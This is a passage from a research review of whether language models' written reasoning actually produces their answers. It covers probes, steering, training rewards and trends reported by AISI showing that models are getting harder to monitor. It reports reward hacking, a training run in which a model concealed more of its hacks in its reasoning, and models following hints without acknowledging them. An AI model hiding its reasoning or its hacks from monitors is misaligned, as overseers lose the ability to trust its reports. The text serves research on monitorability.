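Garcia found that R1-7B followed a wrong last line in 98% of arithmetic problems, even though the earlier steps were correct. Xiong and colleagues tested the same model with planted conclusions, and both the bare and the argued versions end by naming the answer. The model's 76.8% consistency in immediate answering may therefore be mostly copying. If so, the free answers show what happens when the model does more than copy, and the answer stage still changes the result.

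Larger models seem to copy the last line less often, at least on easy arithmetic. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong last line only 1% of the time. But R1-32B, which has the same number of parameters, immediately gave the planted answer and nothing else on 40.5% of GPQA questions and 70.7% of MMLU questions. A model can easily check a short sum, but when it can't recall a statistic, it may have little besides the last line to base its answer on.

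Garcia recommends that researchers measure how well the model answers from the question alone, record where the answer appears in the text, and alter every part of the reasoning, not only the end. For thinking blocks, researchers would remove the sentences that name an answer and rewrite the whole argument so that it leads to the new conclusion. If the model still gave the original correct answer, it could not have reached that answer by copying the last line or by following the argument before it.

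## What the model's internal state shows about where the answer comes from

Experiments that edit text can show that a model used something other than its written conclusion, but not what it used. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it writes, and they use these to test whether it reaches its answer partly independently of the text.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

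The simplest method uses next-token probabilities to find which answer the model is most likely to give at a particular point. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next. In the pens and notebook problem, a researcher could stop the model after its reasoning, add "The answer is", and might find a 70% probability for 17 and 20% for 18.

Probes can look for the answer much earlier, even before the reasoning starts. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers. For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can record the activations just before the reasoning, then average them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" (*μ*_yes) and "no" (*μ*_no). The difference,

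*w* = *μ*_yes − *μ*_no,

is a direction in the space of activations. If the activations for a new question point along *w*, the probe predicts "yes".

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this with steering, the researcher replaces the activations *x* with *x* + *αw* while the model writes, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the steering, and checks whether the answer changes.

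### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applies these methods to five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a claim about sports was plausible. The probes read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning.

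The researchers also took 50 correct responses per model and task and altered the reasoning in two ways. In the removal test, they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the substitution test, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

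| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | −1 to +3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | +7 to +11 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to +24 | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

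The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning helped least, and much less accurately on logical deduction. That makes sense if a model works out logical problems as it writes but can recognize an anachronism immediately.

A probe could predict the model's answer with a high AUC even if every written step affected that answer. For example, when a question puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the model may detect the anachronism immediately, write it down, and base its answer on what it wrote.

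The removal test addresses this more directly. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where removal changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's.

On logical deduction, Qwen2.5-3B kept all 50 of its answers when its reasoning was removed, but its accuracy was 11 points lower when the prompt told it to answer without reasoning. At that rate, about six or seven of the 50 answers should have become wrong. The difference in prompts may explain the discrepancy. The removal test kept the worked examples with their reasoning, which the researchers think made it easier. The low rates of changed answers may therefore overstate how well the models can generally do without written reasoning.

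Substitution changed more answers, especially on anachronisms. A model that could answer correctly without reasoning often gave the wrong answer after reading misleading reasoning. The researchers conclude that the answer forms early but can still change.

The substitution test also produced many correct answers that don't follow from the written reasoning. All 50 original answers were correct, and the edited reasoning was meant to imply the opposite, so every unchanged answer conflicted with it. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the models kept the correct answer 61% of the time. Some edits may have been too slight to imply the opposite clearly, though. On sports, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 32% of its answers when it had no reasoning but only 16% when the reasoning supported the opposite answer.

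### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe's direction, *w*, influences the answer, the researchers steered the models away from their correct answers. For every model and task, steering along *w* changed more answers than equally strong steering in a random direction at right angles to it. The random direction is a control, because strong steering in any direction can damage a model, and a damaged model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will change its answer about half the time.

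GPT-5-mini then judged whether each wrong answer followed from the reasoning before it. In a sample of 200 steered outputs, it found that 148 answers (74%) did not follow. When it judged the same outputs again, the count was 157.

In one of the clearest examples, Gemma 2 2B was asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible, given that limes were the cheapest fruit. The steered model wrote, "We know limes are the cheapest", and then answered that the statement was implausible. Only 40 of the 148 outputs had this form, with true statements followed by an answer they didn't support. The other 108 also contained false statements, and many may be incoherent. Such outputs became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that part of the 74% comes from damage to the model.

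In another 47 outputs, the false answer did follow from the text because the model had written something false to support it. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player when it was pushed towards calling a sports claim plausible. The same kind of push can therefore change only the answer, or both the answer and the reasoning that supports it.

The researchers argue that when correct reasoning precedes a changed answer, steering the model must have affected the answer without going through the written reasoning. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary outputs than it seems, because they steered the model at every token, including those that state the answer. The steering could therefore have changed the final word directly. Steering only during the reasoning and stopping before the answer would show whether the answer still changes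 without that direct effect.

Every steered answer in this analysis was wrong, so the experiment doesn't reproduce a correct answer after faulty reasoning. The researchers suggest one could arise when a model that was confident at the start makes a mistake midway, because returning to its first answer may work better than following the mistake to its conclusion. To test this, researchers could collect unedited responses whose stated answer differs from the one their reasoning implies, and check which of the two the probe had predicted.

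The evidence is also weaker for reasoning models. In gpt-oss-20b, the only one tested, the probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering had hardly more effect than a random push, and it barely changed the answers even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

### When the answer settles before the text states it

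In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the reasoning instead of reading it only once at the start. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each written step, they used the logit lens to get a probability for the correct answer. This method applies the model's final output calculation to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

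They treat the model as having settled on the answer when that probability exceeds 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer has appeared anywhere in it. A step is a mismatch if only one of these is true. On average, the model and the text matched on 61.9% of steps.

This mismatch concerns when the model reaches the answer, not whether the answer follows from the text. Suppose a model writes three steps for the pens and notebook problem: the pens cost 12 dollars, the notebook adds 5, and the total is 17. If the probability of 17 is already 0.6 after the first step, the first two steps count as mismatches, even though the text leads to 17. If the written steps instead led to 18 but the model answered 17, and the probability of 17 stayed below 0.3 until the end, every step would count as agreement, even though the answer doesn't follow from the text.

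The researchers ran five overlapping detectors, which flagged mismatches 168,302 times.

| Name in the paper | What the detector looks for | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch during which the answer's probability barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | A jump in probability with no matching change in whether the text has stated the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A confident disagreement between the internal reading and the text | 15.5% |
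| Silent error correction | Several steps of disagreement followed by agreement | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | An answer that settles at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret the largest group as text written after the answer had settled. Despite the name, these steps may contain nothing false.

Two of the other names also suggest more than the detectors measure. A "contradictory state" can occur when the text hasn't stated the answer yet, even if the text doesn't support a different answer. This may be why the pattern almost always appeared together with premature convergence (correlation 0.94). "Silent error correction" can appear without a written error, when a model settles on an answer early and its text reaches that answer a few steps later. The 5.2% therefore isn't a rate of silent corrections in the sense used in this report.

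Two tests support the claim that much of the text in the largest group has little effect on the answer. In the first, the researchers cut the reasoning short and had the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at a step that only this detector had flagged than when they cut at a random step. In the second, they replaced the text of such steps with text from elsewhere, and accuracy barely changed. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

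To test whether the settled answer matters, Li and colleagues weakened the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer's token. For a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on planning problems, this changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases. That was the largest effect they found, but it comes from only 20 problems, and they reported the strongest result from several settings. A strength of 1 removes the direction, while the higher strengths they tried (3, 5 and 10) reverse it and push the model away from the answer. The largest effects were also in late layers, where interfering with the answer's token can change the output directly. The test shows that the model uses this direction, but not that the answer was settled early.

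The models' answers often settled before the text stated them, but the earlier text may still have helped. Agreement tended to be lowest where written reasoning improved accuracy most (correlation −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set), though this depended heavily on the planning problems. A model might need the first few steps to find the answer and then write several more before stating it. That would also explain why the probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which read the model's internal state before it had written the first step, did worst on logical deduction.

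### The reverse case as a control

If a process outside the written reasoning can produce a correct answer after wrong reasoning, it might also produce a wrong answer after correct reasoning. Comparing the two cases can help find where the answer stops following from the reasoning.

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a user presses Qwen3-32B to change its answer over eight rounds. The paper measures the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer letter, and sorts the responses by whether the reasoning and the stated answer were correct.

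| Reasoning | Stated answer | Responses | Mean probability of the correct letter | Correct letter most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8% |
| Wrong | Correct | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In the second row, the correct letter usually had the highest probability, but the model still gave a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the user's challenges interfered while the model wrote its reply, because this happened mostly in rounds where the user named a wrong option. The probabilities alone can't confirm this, because a model that samples its tokens will also sometimes write a less probable letter.

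The third row describes the case this report is about. After wrong reasoning, the correct letter was the most probable in only about 3 of 197 responses, and its average probability was 5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. If the model had settled on the correct answer earlier and ignored its reasoning, the correct letter should have been highly probable. Instead, the probabilities followed the reasoning, as they usually did in the other two rows.

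So in these conversations, the model seems to have settled on the correct answer after the reasoning ended. It may have solved the problem again in its reply, as some models did in experiments with rewritten conclusions. It may also have returned to an answer it gave earlier in the conversation. The user's suggestions can't have supplied the correct letter, because they always named wrong options. Some of the 197 could be due to chance, since a model will pick a letter with a 5% probability about once in 20 tries.

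The result doesn't rule out that the model still represents its early answer internally. Next-token probabilities show which answer the model is most likely to give, but a probe might still find the correct one in the activations. Repeated pressure from a user is also unusual, and a model answering a single question has no earlier reply to return to.

A separate thinking block seems to make these breaks more likely. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still supported the correct answer in about 50% of its first wrong answers on the two multiple-choice sets. With thinking off, that fell to between 13% and 15%. Gemma 4, which reasoned in its ordinary reply, had rates of 19% and 22%, but from only 21 and 9 responses.

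A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer when no user is pressuring it. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested five models on true-or-false problems in Boolean logic, using unfamiliar names for the logical operations. In problems seven levels deep, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and its written reasoning was correct in all of them. Its reasoning was also correct in 17 of its 19 errors on problems that mixed different operations. The researchers describe the errors at depth seven as systematic, which suggests they weren't random slips, but the study compares written outputs and doesn't show what happened inside the model.

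On true-or-false questions, a model that reaches a wrong conclusion and then states the opposite gives a correct answer, but such cases would be rare if the reasoning were usually right. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 95% of responses and states the opposite of its conclusion in 10%, whether or not the reasoning was right. It would give a wrong answer after correct reasoning in 9.5% of responses and a correct answer after wrong reasoning in 0.5%. One mechanism could therefore produce both kinds of mismatch at very different rates. Whether it does is unknown, because a count of errors leaves out every response with a correct answer.

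### Solving more without written reasoning

Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out any working. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests models before their release. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

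In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written steps. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models in the tests solved were estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models solve more without written reasoning when their base model, the version that exists before later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives each of *N* tokens the probability *pᵢ* just before seeing it, then

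perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a model that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers try to lower perplexity, and unwritten reasoning improves as a side effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, and asks all leading laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models.

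OpenAI also found that some architecture changes help. draganover points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. That would let it do more computation before each token.

These abilities make mismatches possible on harder problems. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, the small models answered correctly after irrelevant reasoning mostly when the problem was short. A model that can do competition mathematics without written steps could write a faulty solution to a much harder problem and still answer correctly.

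Mismatches may not become more common overall as models improve, because better models also make fewer mistakes in their written reasoning. In a hypothetical example, an older model reasons wrongly on 10% of problems and still answers a tenth of those correctly, so 1% of its responses are mismatches. A newer model reasons wrongly on only 2% of problems but answers 60% of those correctly, so 1.2% of its responses are mismatches. The overall rate is nearly the same, but an error in the newer model's reasoning is much weaker evidence that its answer is wrong.

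## How training on answers alone affects agreement between reasoning and answer

Developers usually turn a language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. With an answer-only reward, the score depends on whether the stated answer matches the key, sometimes with a small bonus for correct formatting. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 rely mainly on rewards of this kind. Under such a reward, a correct answer earns the same score whether or not it follows from the written reasoning.

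### Two responses with the same reward

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several responses to the same problem. A program gives each response a reward *rᵢ* and converts it into an advantage,

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage, including the reasoning, and lowers it in responses with a negative one. Here are four invented responses to the pens and notebook problem, where the correct answer is 17.

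| Response | Reasoning | Stated answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. | 17 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 × 4 = 13. 13 + 5 = 18. | 17 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 × 4 = 13. 13 + 5 = 18. | 18 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. | 18 | 0 | −1 |

A and B earn the same reward, although only A's answer follows from its reasoning. B and C contain identical reasoning, which training makes more likely because of B and less likely, by the same amount, because of C, so the two effects cancel. Training on this pair therefore directly strengthens the mismatch between reasoning and answer, because it makes the model more likely to write 17, and less likely to write 18, after reasoning that ends on 18.

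An answer-only reward can still improve reasoning indirectly. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* after sound reasoning and *q* after faulty reasoning, its average reward is *p* − *q* higher after sound reasoning. A model that follows its written reasoning might have a *p* of 95% and a *q* of 5%, so training would strongly favour sound reasoning. In the table, both are 50%, so training favours neither kind. The more easily a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, the less this reward does to keep the two consistent. That may be one reason Skywork-OR1, which had further reinforcement learning, followed planted conclusions less often than R1-32B.

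### Mismatches during training

Cao and colleagues tracked mismatches between reasoning and answer during the training of four Qwen models, which have 2 to 7 billion parameters and handle both images and text. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and correct format. The tasks were judging positions and distances in pictures, solving mathematics problems with figures, and finding the missing element in visual patterns. Versions of each model from early, middle and late in training then answered the training questions, producing about 719,000 usable responses. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer matched its thinking block.

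Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were rarer in the perception tasks than in mathematics and puzzles. When the two answers differed, the stated answer was correct more often than the one implied by the thinking block. Rewarding only the stated answer should have this effect. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, since a thinking block with no conclusion counts as a mismatch and can't imply a correct answer.

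In some of the printed cases, the answer clearly contradicts the reasoning. Asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the trailer was closer because the cone looked smaller, then correctly answered "traffic cone". With two options, the correct answer could easily be luck. Another question asked which shapes contained a kangaroo and had five options. The model wrote that the kangaroo was in the square and the triangle but not the circle, then chose the correct option, the circle and the square.

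After training, this model's mismatch rate over all usable responses was between 8.1% and 16.3% on five test sets. Ovalle and colleagues found a much lower rate of about 2.6% in English text, but the two studies used different tasks, models and judges. The increase during training is better evidence than the final rates that the reward had an effect. However, mismatches might also have become more common under some other kind of training, which the study doesn't test.

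On the visual puzzles in PuzzleVQA, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses had a correct answer with a mismatch, which is 17% of its correct answers. Its stated answers were right in 78% of responses with a mismatch and 75% of those without one. A mismatch was therefore not a sign that the answer might be wrong, although it was a strong sign of this in the multilingual exam questions. The model seems to have found many of the puzzle answers without the reasoning it wrote.

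The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had a mismatch rate of 100% on PuzzleVQA and 96.6% on a harder set of puzzles. These rates probably come mostly from missing conclusions rather than contradictions. According to GPT-5's instructions for the puzzles, the thinking is often short and may name no option, and Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write incomplete or empty reasoning. Qwen2-VL-2B still answered 51.1% of the PuzzleVQA questions correctly.

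### Tasks that need no written reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured two properties of a model's reasoning before and after answer-only training on 40 synthetic tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and matrix operations. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which hadn't previously learned to write a thinking block.

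The first is sufficiency. A program deletes the stated answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to reach an answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A score near 0 suggests the text is too vague to give an answer by itself, like the no-conclusion form of mismatch. A high score doesn't rule out a mismatch, because the test never compares GPT-4o-mini's answer with the stated one. For example, Response B would score 1 if GPT-4o-mini got 18 from it both times.

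The second is causal importance, which measures how much the model's answer changes as it reads more of its own reasoning. If *p_k* is the probability of the stated answer after the first *k* of *T* reasoning tokens, then

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p_k*, *p_T*).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when *p_k* equals *p_T*. With base-2 logarithms, a probability that jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through the reasoning gives a score of about 0.27. If the jump comes after the first fifth, the score is about 0.11.

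Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began or soon after. On one task, rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this version was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that wrote reasoning. On the other tasks, it was 18 points less accurate. This pattern is expected if the reward improves reasoning only where the answer depends on it. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the rest, sufficiency fell in 63% of cases.

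Training on reasoning that doesn't match the problem can teach a model to give correct answers that don't follow from its written reasoning, even without a reward. Puduppully and colleagues trained models to write reasoning from unrelated problems, and the models still solved 82% of problems of familiar size. A model trained without reasoning solved 87.6%, so the irrelevant text doesn't seem to have helped.

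Unreadable text can also help a model solve problems. When the researchers scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each training example, the model learned to write scrambled text, and none of its reasoning passed their checker. It still solved 74.9% of problems with fifteen operations, compared with 24.7% for the model trained without reasoning.

Even training on perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee valid reasoning on harder problems. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations, the most used in training. Not all of these are mismatches between reasoning and answer, because in about half the only error was a step that used the wrong quantity or named one not in the problem, and the last line could still give the stated answer. These models had only 124 million parameters and learned by imitation, so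 the results show that a model can give correct answers with invalid reasoning, but not how often training with a reward causes this.

### Answer thrashing

If the answer key is wrong, rewarding only the final answer can train a model to contradict its own correct reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests of the model, describes a case from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. In its reasoning, the model reduced the problem to −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, and reached 24 several times. But it kept returning to 48, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident". In its reply after the reasoning, it derived 24 once more and then gave the area as 48 square centimetres.

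The correct area is 24, but the answer key used in training wrongly listed 48, so the model had received higher rewards for that answer. Anthropic calls this back-and-forth between two answers "answer thrashing" and says it often occurred on problems with a wrong key. A grader using the same key would count the response as a correct answer that doesn't match its reasoning, even though the reasoning was right and 48 is wrong.

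Anthropic's explanation is that the model had memorised 48, which conflicted with the calculation it wrote out. Two tests of the model's internal activity support this. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output, linked the final 48 to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" when applied to a token in the problem statement.

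The same thing happened to responses B and C in the invented group. When reasoning leads to 24 but only 48 earns a reward, training strengthens the step from 24 to 48. A correct answer key could also lead a model to memorise an answer, but this would be much harder to spot because the memorised answer would usually agree with the reasoning. They would differ only when the reasoning went wrong, and the model would then state a correct answer that its text didn't support.

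This explanation of correct answers after faulty reasoning is plausible, but the system card reports no such case and gives no rate for answer thrashing. Anthropic estimates that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. That figure doesn't measure how often answer thrashing occurred, because the feature was also active in many long chains of thought without any sign of distress. Anthropic didn't observe answer thrashing in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

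### Adding a reward for agreement

One remedy is to reward agreement between the reasoning and the answer as well as correctness. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on examples labelled by GPT-5 to estimate the probability that the question and reasoning together entail the stated answer. They used this probability as a second reward. On test examples, the classifier matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall and 81% in mathematics.

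They normalise the two rewards separately before adding them:

*A* = *α* (*r*_task − *μ*_task) / *σ*_task + *β* (*r*_cons − *μ*_cons) / *σ*_cons.

Here *r*_task covers correctness and format, *r*_cons is the consistency reward, and *α* and *β* are their weights. The puzzles used *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. With these values and a classifier that is always right, responses A to D have advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Response A, which is correct and consistent, now has the highest advantage. Response B's advantage is still positive, so training encourages it too, but less strongly than before.

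Normalising the rewards separately matters most when every response in a group is correct. The correctness rewards are then equal, so if the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, all the variation would come from consistency. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale that variation to a standard deviation of 1, however small its original weight. With separate normalisation, *β* limits the effect of consistency.

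These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The mismatch rates cover all usable responses, both correct and wrong.

| Test set | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, with consistency reward | Mismatch rate, answer-only | Mismatch rate, with consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (perception) | 77.8% | 78.2% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% | 69.3% | 9.9% | 6.5% |
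| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% | 76.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The small change on CVBench may reflect how little the researchers used the reward there. On the perception data, they switched it on after 200 steps, gave it a weight of 0.05, and kept it on for about 100 steps. On the puzzles, they switched it on after 400 steps and left it on.

The accuracy gain on MathVision may come from the model finishing more of its responses, and may have little to do with better reasoning. With the answer-only reward, 27.2% of the consistent responses were correct, but only 13.0% of all responses were. Both figures can be right only if fewer than 60% of the responses were usable, with the rest counted as wrong but left out of the mismatch rate. Training limited responses to 512 tokens on mathematics, so many may have stopped before giving an answer. With the consistency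 reward, the share of consistent responses that were correct was slightly lower (26.4%), even though overall accuracy rose.

Across four models and five test sets, the mismatch rate fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and rose in three. The smallest model's mismatch rate on MathVision rose from 47.0% to 54.8%, while its accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. On PuzzleVQA, the same model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but its mismatch rate barely fell, from 100% to 99.9%. If a model never writes a conclusion, its responses all get similarly low consistency scores, so there is little difference in consistency to reward.

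Pushing harder for agreement reduced accuracy. When Cao and colleagues added the rewards before normalising, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mismatch rate fell to about 1% or less on three test sets, but the model was 1 to 3 points less accurate on all five than with separate normalisation. On CVBench, replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini as the consistency judge lowered the mismatch rate from 7.4% to 6.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.3% and raised the share of responses whose wrong answer matched their reasoning from 19.0% to 22.1%. A model can remove the mismatch in response B by correcting its arithmetic or by changing its answer to 18, which would match the reasoning but be wrong.

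Training a model first on another model's reasoning can also strengthen the link between its own reasoning and answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both of their scores had ended near zero, and first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Two or eight examples raised final sufficiency from below 0.1 to nearly 0.5, and 512 examples raised it to about 0.75. Their showcase example still contains an error, unless it is a misprint. The reasoning correctly extracts a row as "5 8" but then lists it in the resulting grid as "5 5".

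They also added sufficiency or causal importance to the reward. Either one generally improved both scores without lowering accuracy. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also scored the text after removing any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Rewards that backfire

The reward for causal importance had much worse effects in Yu, Chen and colleagues' *CRoS* (2026), which trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With the answer-only reward, the model's reasoning averaged 1,890 tokens. Adding the causal importance reward cut this to 316 tokens, and only about 30% of the reasoning texts explicitly derived the final answer. Accuracy on the new puzzles fell from 41.8% to 34.2%.

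The researchers attribute this to the reward, which measures how much the answer changes when part of the reasoning is missing. A model can score well by writing little of use and guessing at the end, because its answer isn't settled until then. The reward was meant to make the answer depend on the written reasoning, but it seems to have produced more text that didn't lead to an answer. Only one of the two studies found this, possibly because they used different models and tasks.

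A reward based on inserted errors backfired in a different way. The reward is higher when an added mistake changes the answer, so a model that repairs the mistake gets a lower reward. The share of reasoning texts with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. On an arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. This kind of reward discourages silent corrections, but it also discourages explicit ones, which keep the answer consistent with the text.

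CRoS changes only the order of the steps. For reasoning *s* and its scrambled versions *s̃ⱼ*, the score is

*F* = *ℓ*(*s*) − (1/*M*) Σ *ℓ*(*s̃ⱼ*),

where *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the stated answer's tokens and *M* is the number of scrambled versions. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 after the steps in order and 0.5 after scrambled steps, *F* is about 0.64. If the reasoning points to a different answer in either order, the stated answer is unlikely both times and *F* is near zero. The training program ranks the correct responses to each question by this score and adjusts their rewards accordingly.

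With this reward, the model's reasoning stayed almost as long as with the answer-only reward, and its accuracy on the new puzzles was 46.8%. More responses also had both a correct answer and reasoning that a model judge accepted, mostly because accuracy was higher, though Yu, Chen and colleagues report this as better reasoning. In single attempts, the judge accepted the reasoning behind about 42% of correct answers from each of the CRoS, answer-only and original models, so by this measure neither reward changed how often correct answers came with sound reasoning.

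The score also comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it measures how much that copy depends on the order of the steps. The model in training may come to use its reasoning differently.

### Agreement on the surface

A deeper objection to all these rewards is that training on the text may change what the model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. Google accidentally tested something similar when it applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

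Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. Words related to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before.

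The penalty made the reasoning look better while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

Unlike this penalty, a consistency reward doesn't discourage any particular admission. But a model can still earn it with a cosmetic change. Response B could become "3 × 4 = 13. 13 + 5 = 17", which moves the silent correction into the reasoning. A judge that only compares the reasoning's conclusion with the final answer will miss it.

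The traffic cone example looks a little like this. After training with the consistency reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote that the cone looked smaller and that the trailer was farther back, but it now treated the cone's "size and position" as signs that the cone was closer. The position is a good reason for that conclusion, but the smaller size isn't, and before the extra training the model had treated smaller size as a sign of distance. Cao and colleagues' main measure compares conclusions, so it can't show how often the reasoning improved and how often only its last line changed.

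Yu, Chen and colleagues also used a test that is harder to pass through superficial changes to the reasoning. They added hints to questions, such as a professor's supposed answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The original model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of these cases, compared with 18.8% after answer-only training. Rewarding sufficiency, which trains the reasoning to lead clearly to an answer, lowered the rate to 13.3%. Some models trained with the inserted-error reward wrote the correct formula, then gave a wrong result that matched the hint.

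With CRoS, the rate rose to 34.0%, which suggests that rewarding reasoning doesn't have to make it less honest. But the model also followed hints more often, in 21.8% of cases compared with 13.9% after answer-only training. If both measures count the same changes of answer, it followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14% of cases, up from 11%. It was also less likely to decline questions that have no good answer. The researchers suspect that a model that relies more on its reasoning will also adopt an answer that its reasoning should not have reached.

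## Whether graders and monitors notice

Answer-only rewards and the usual measurements of accuracy check only a model's final answer, so a correct answer always passes, even if it does not follow from the written reasoning.

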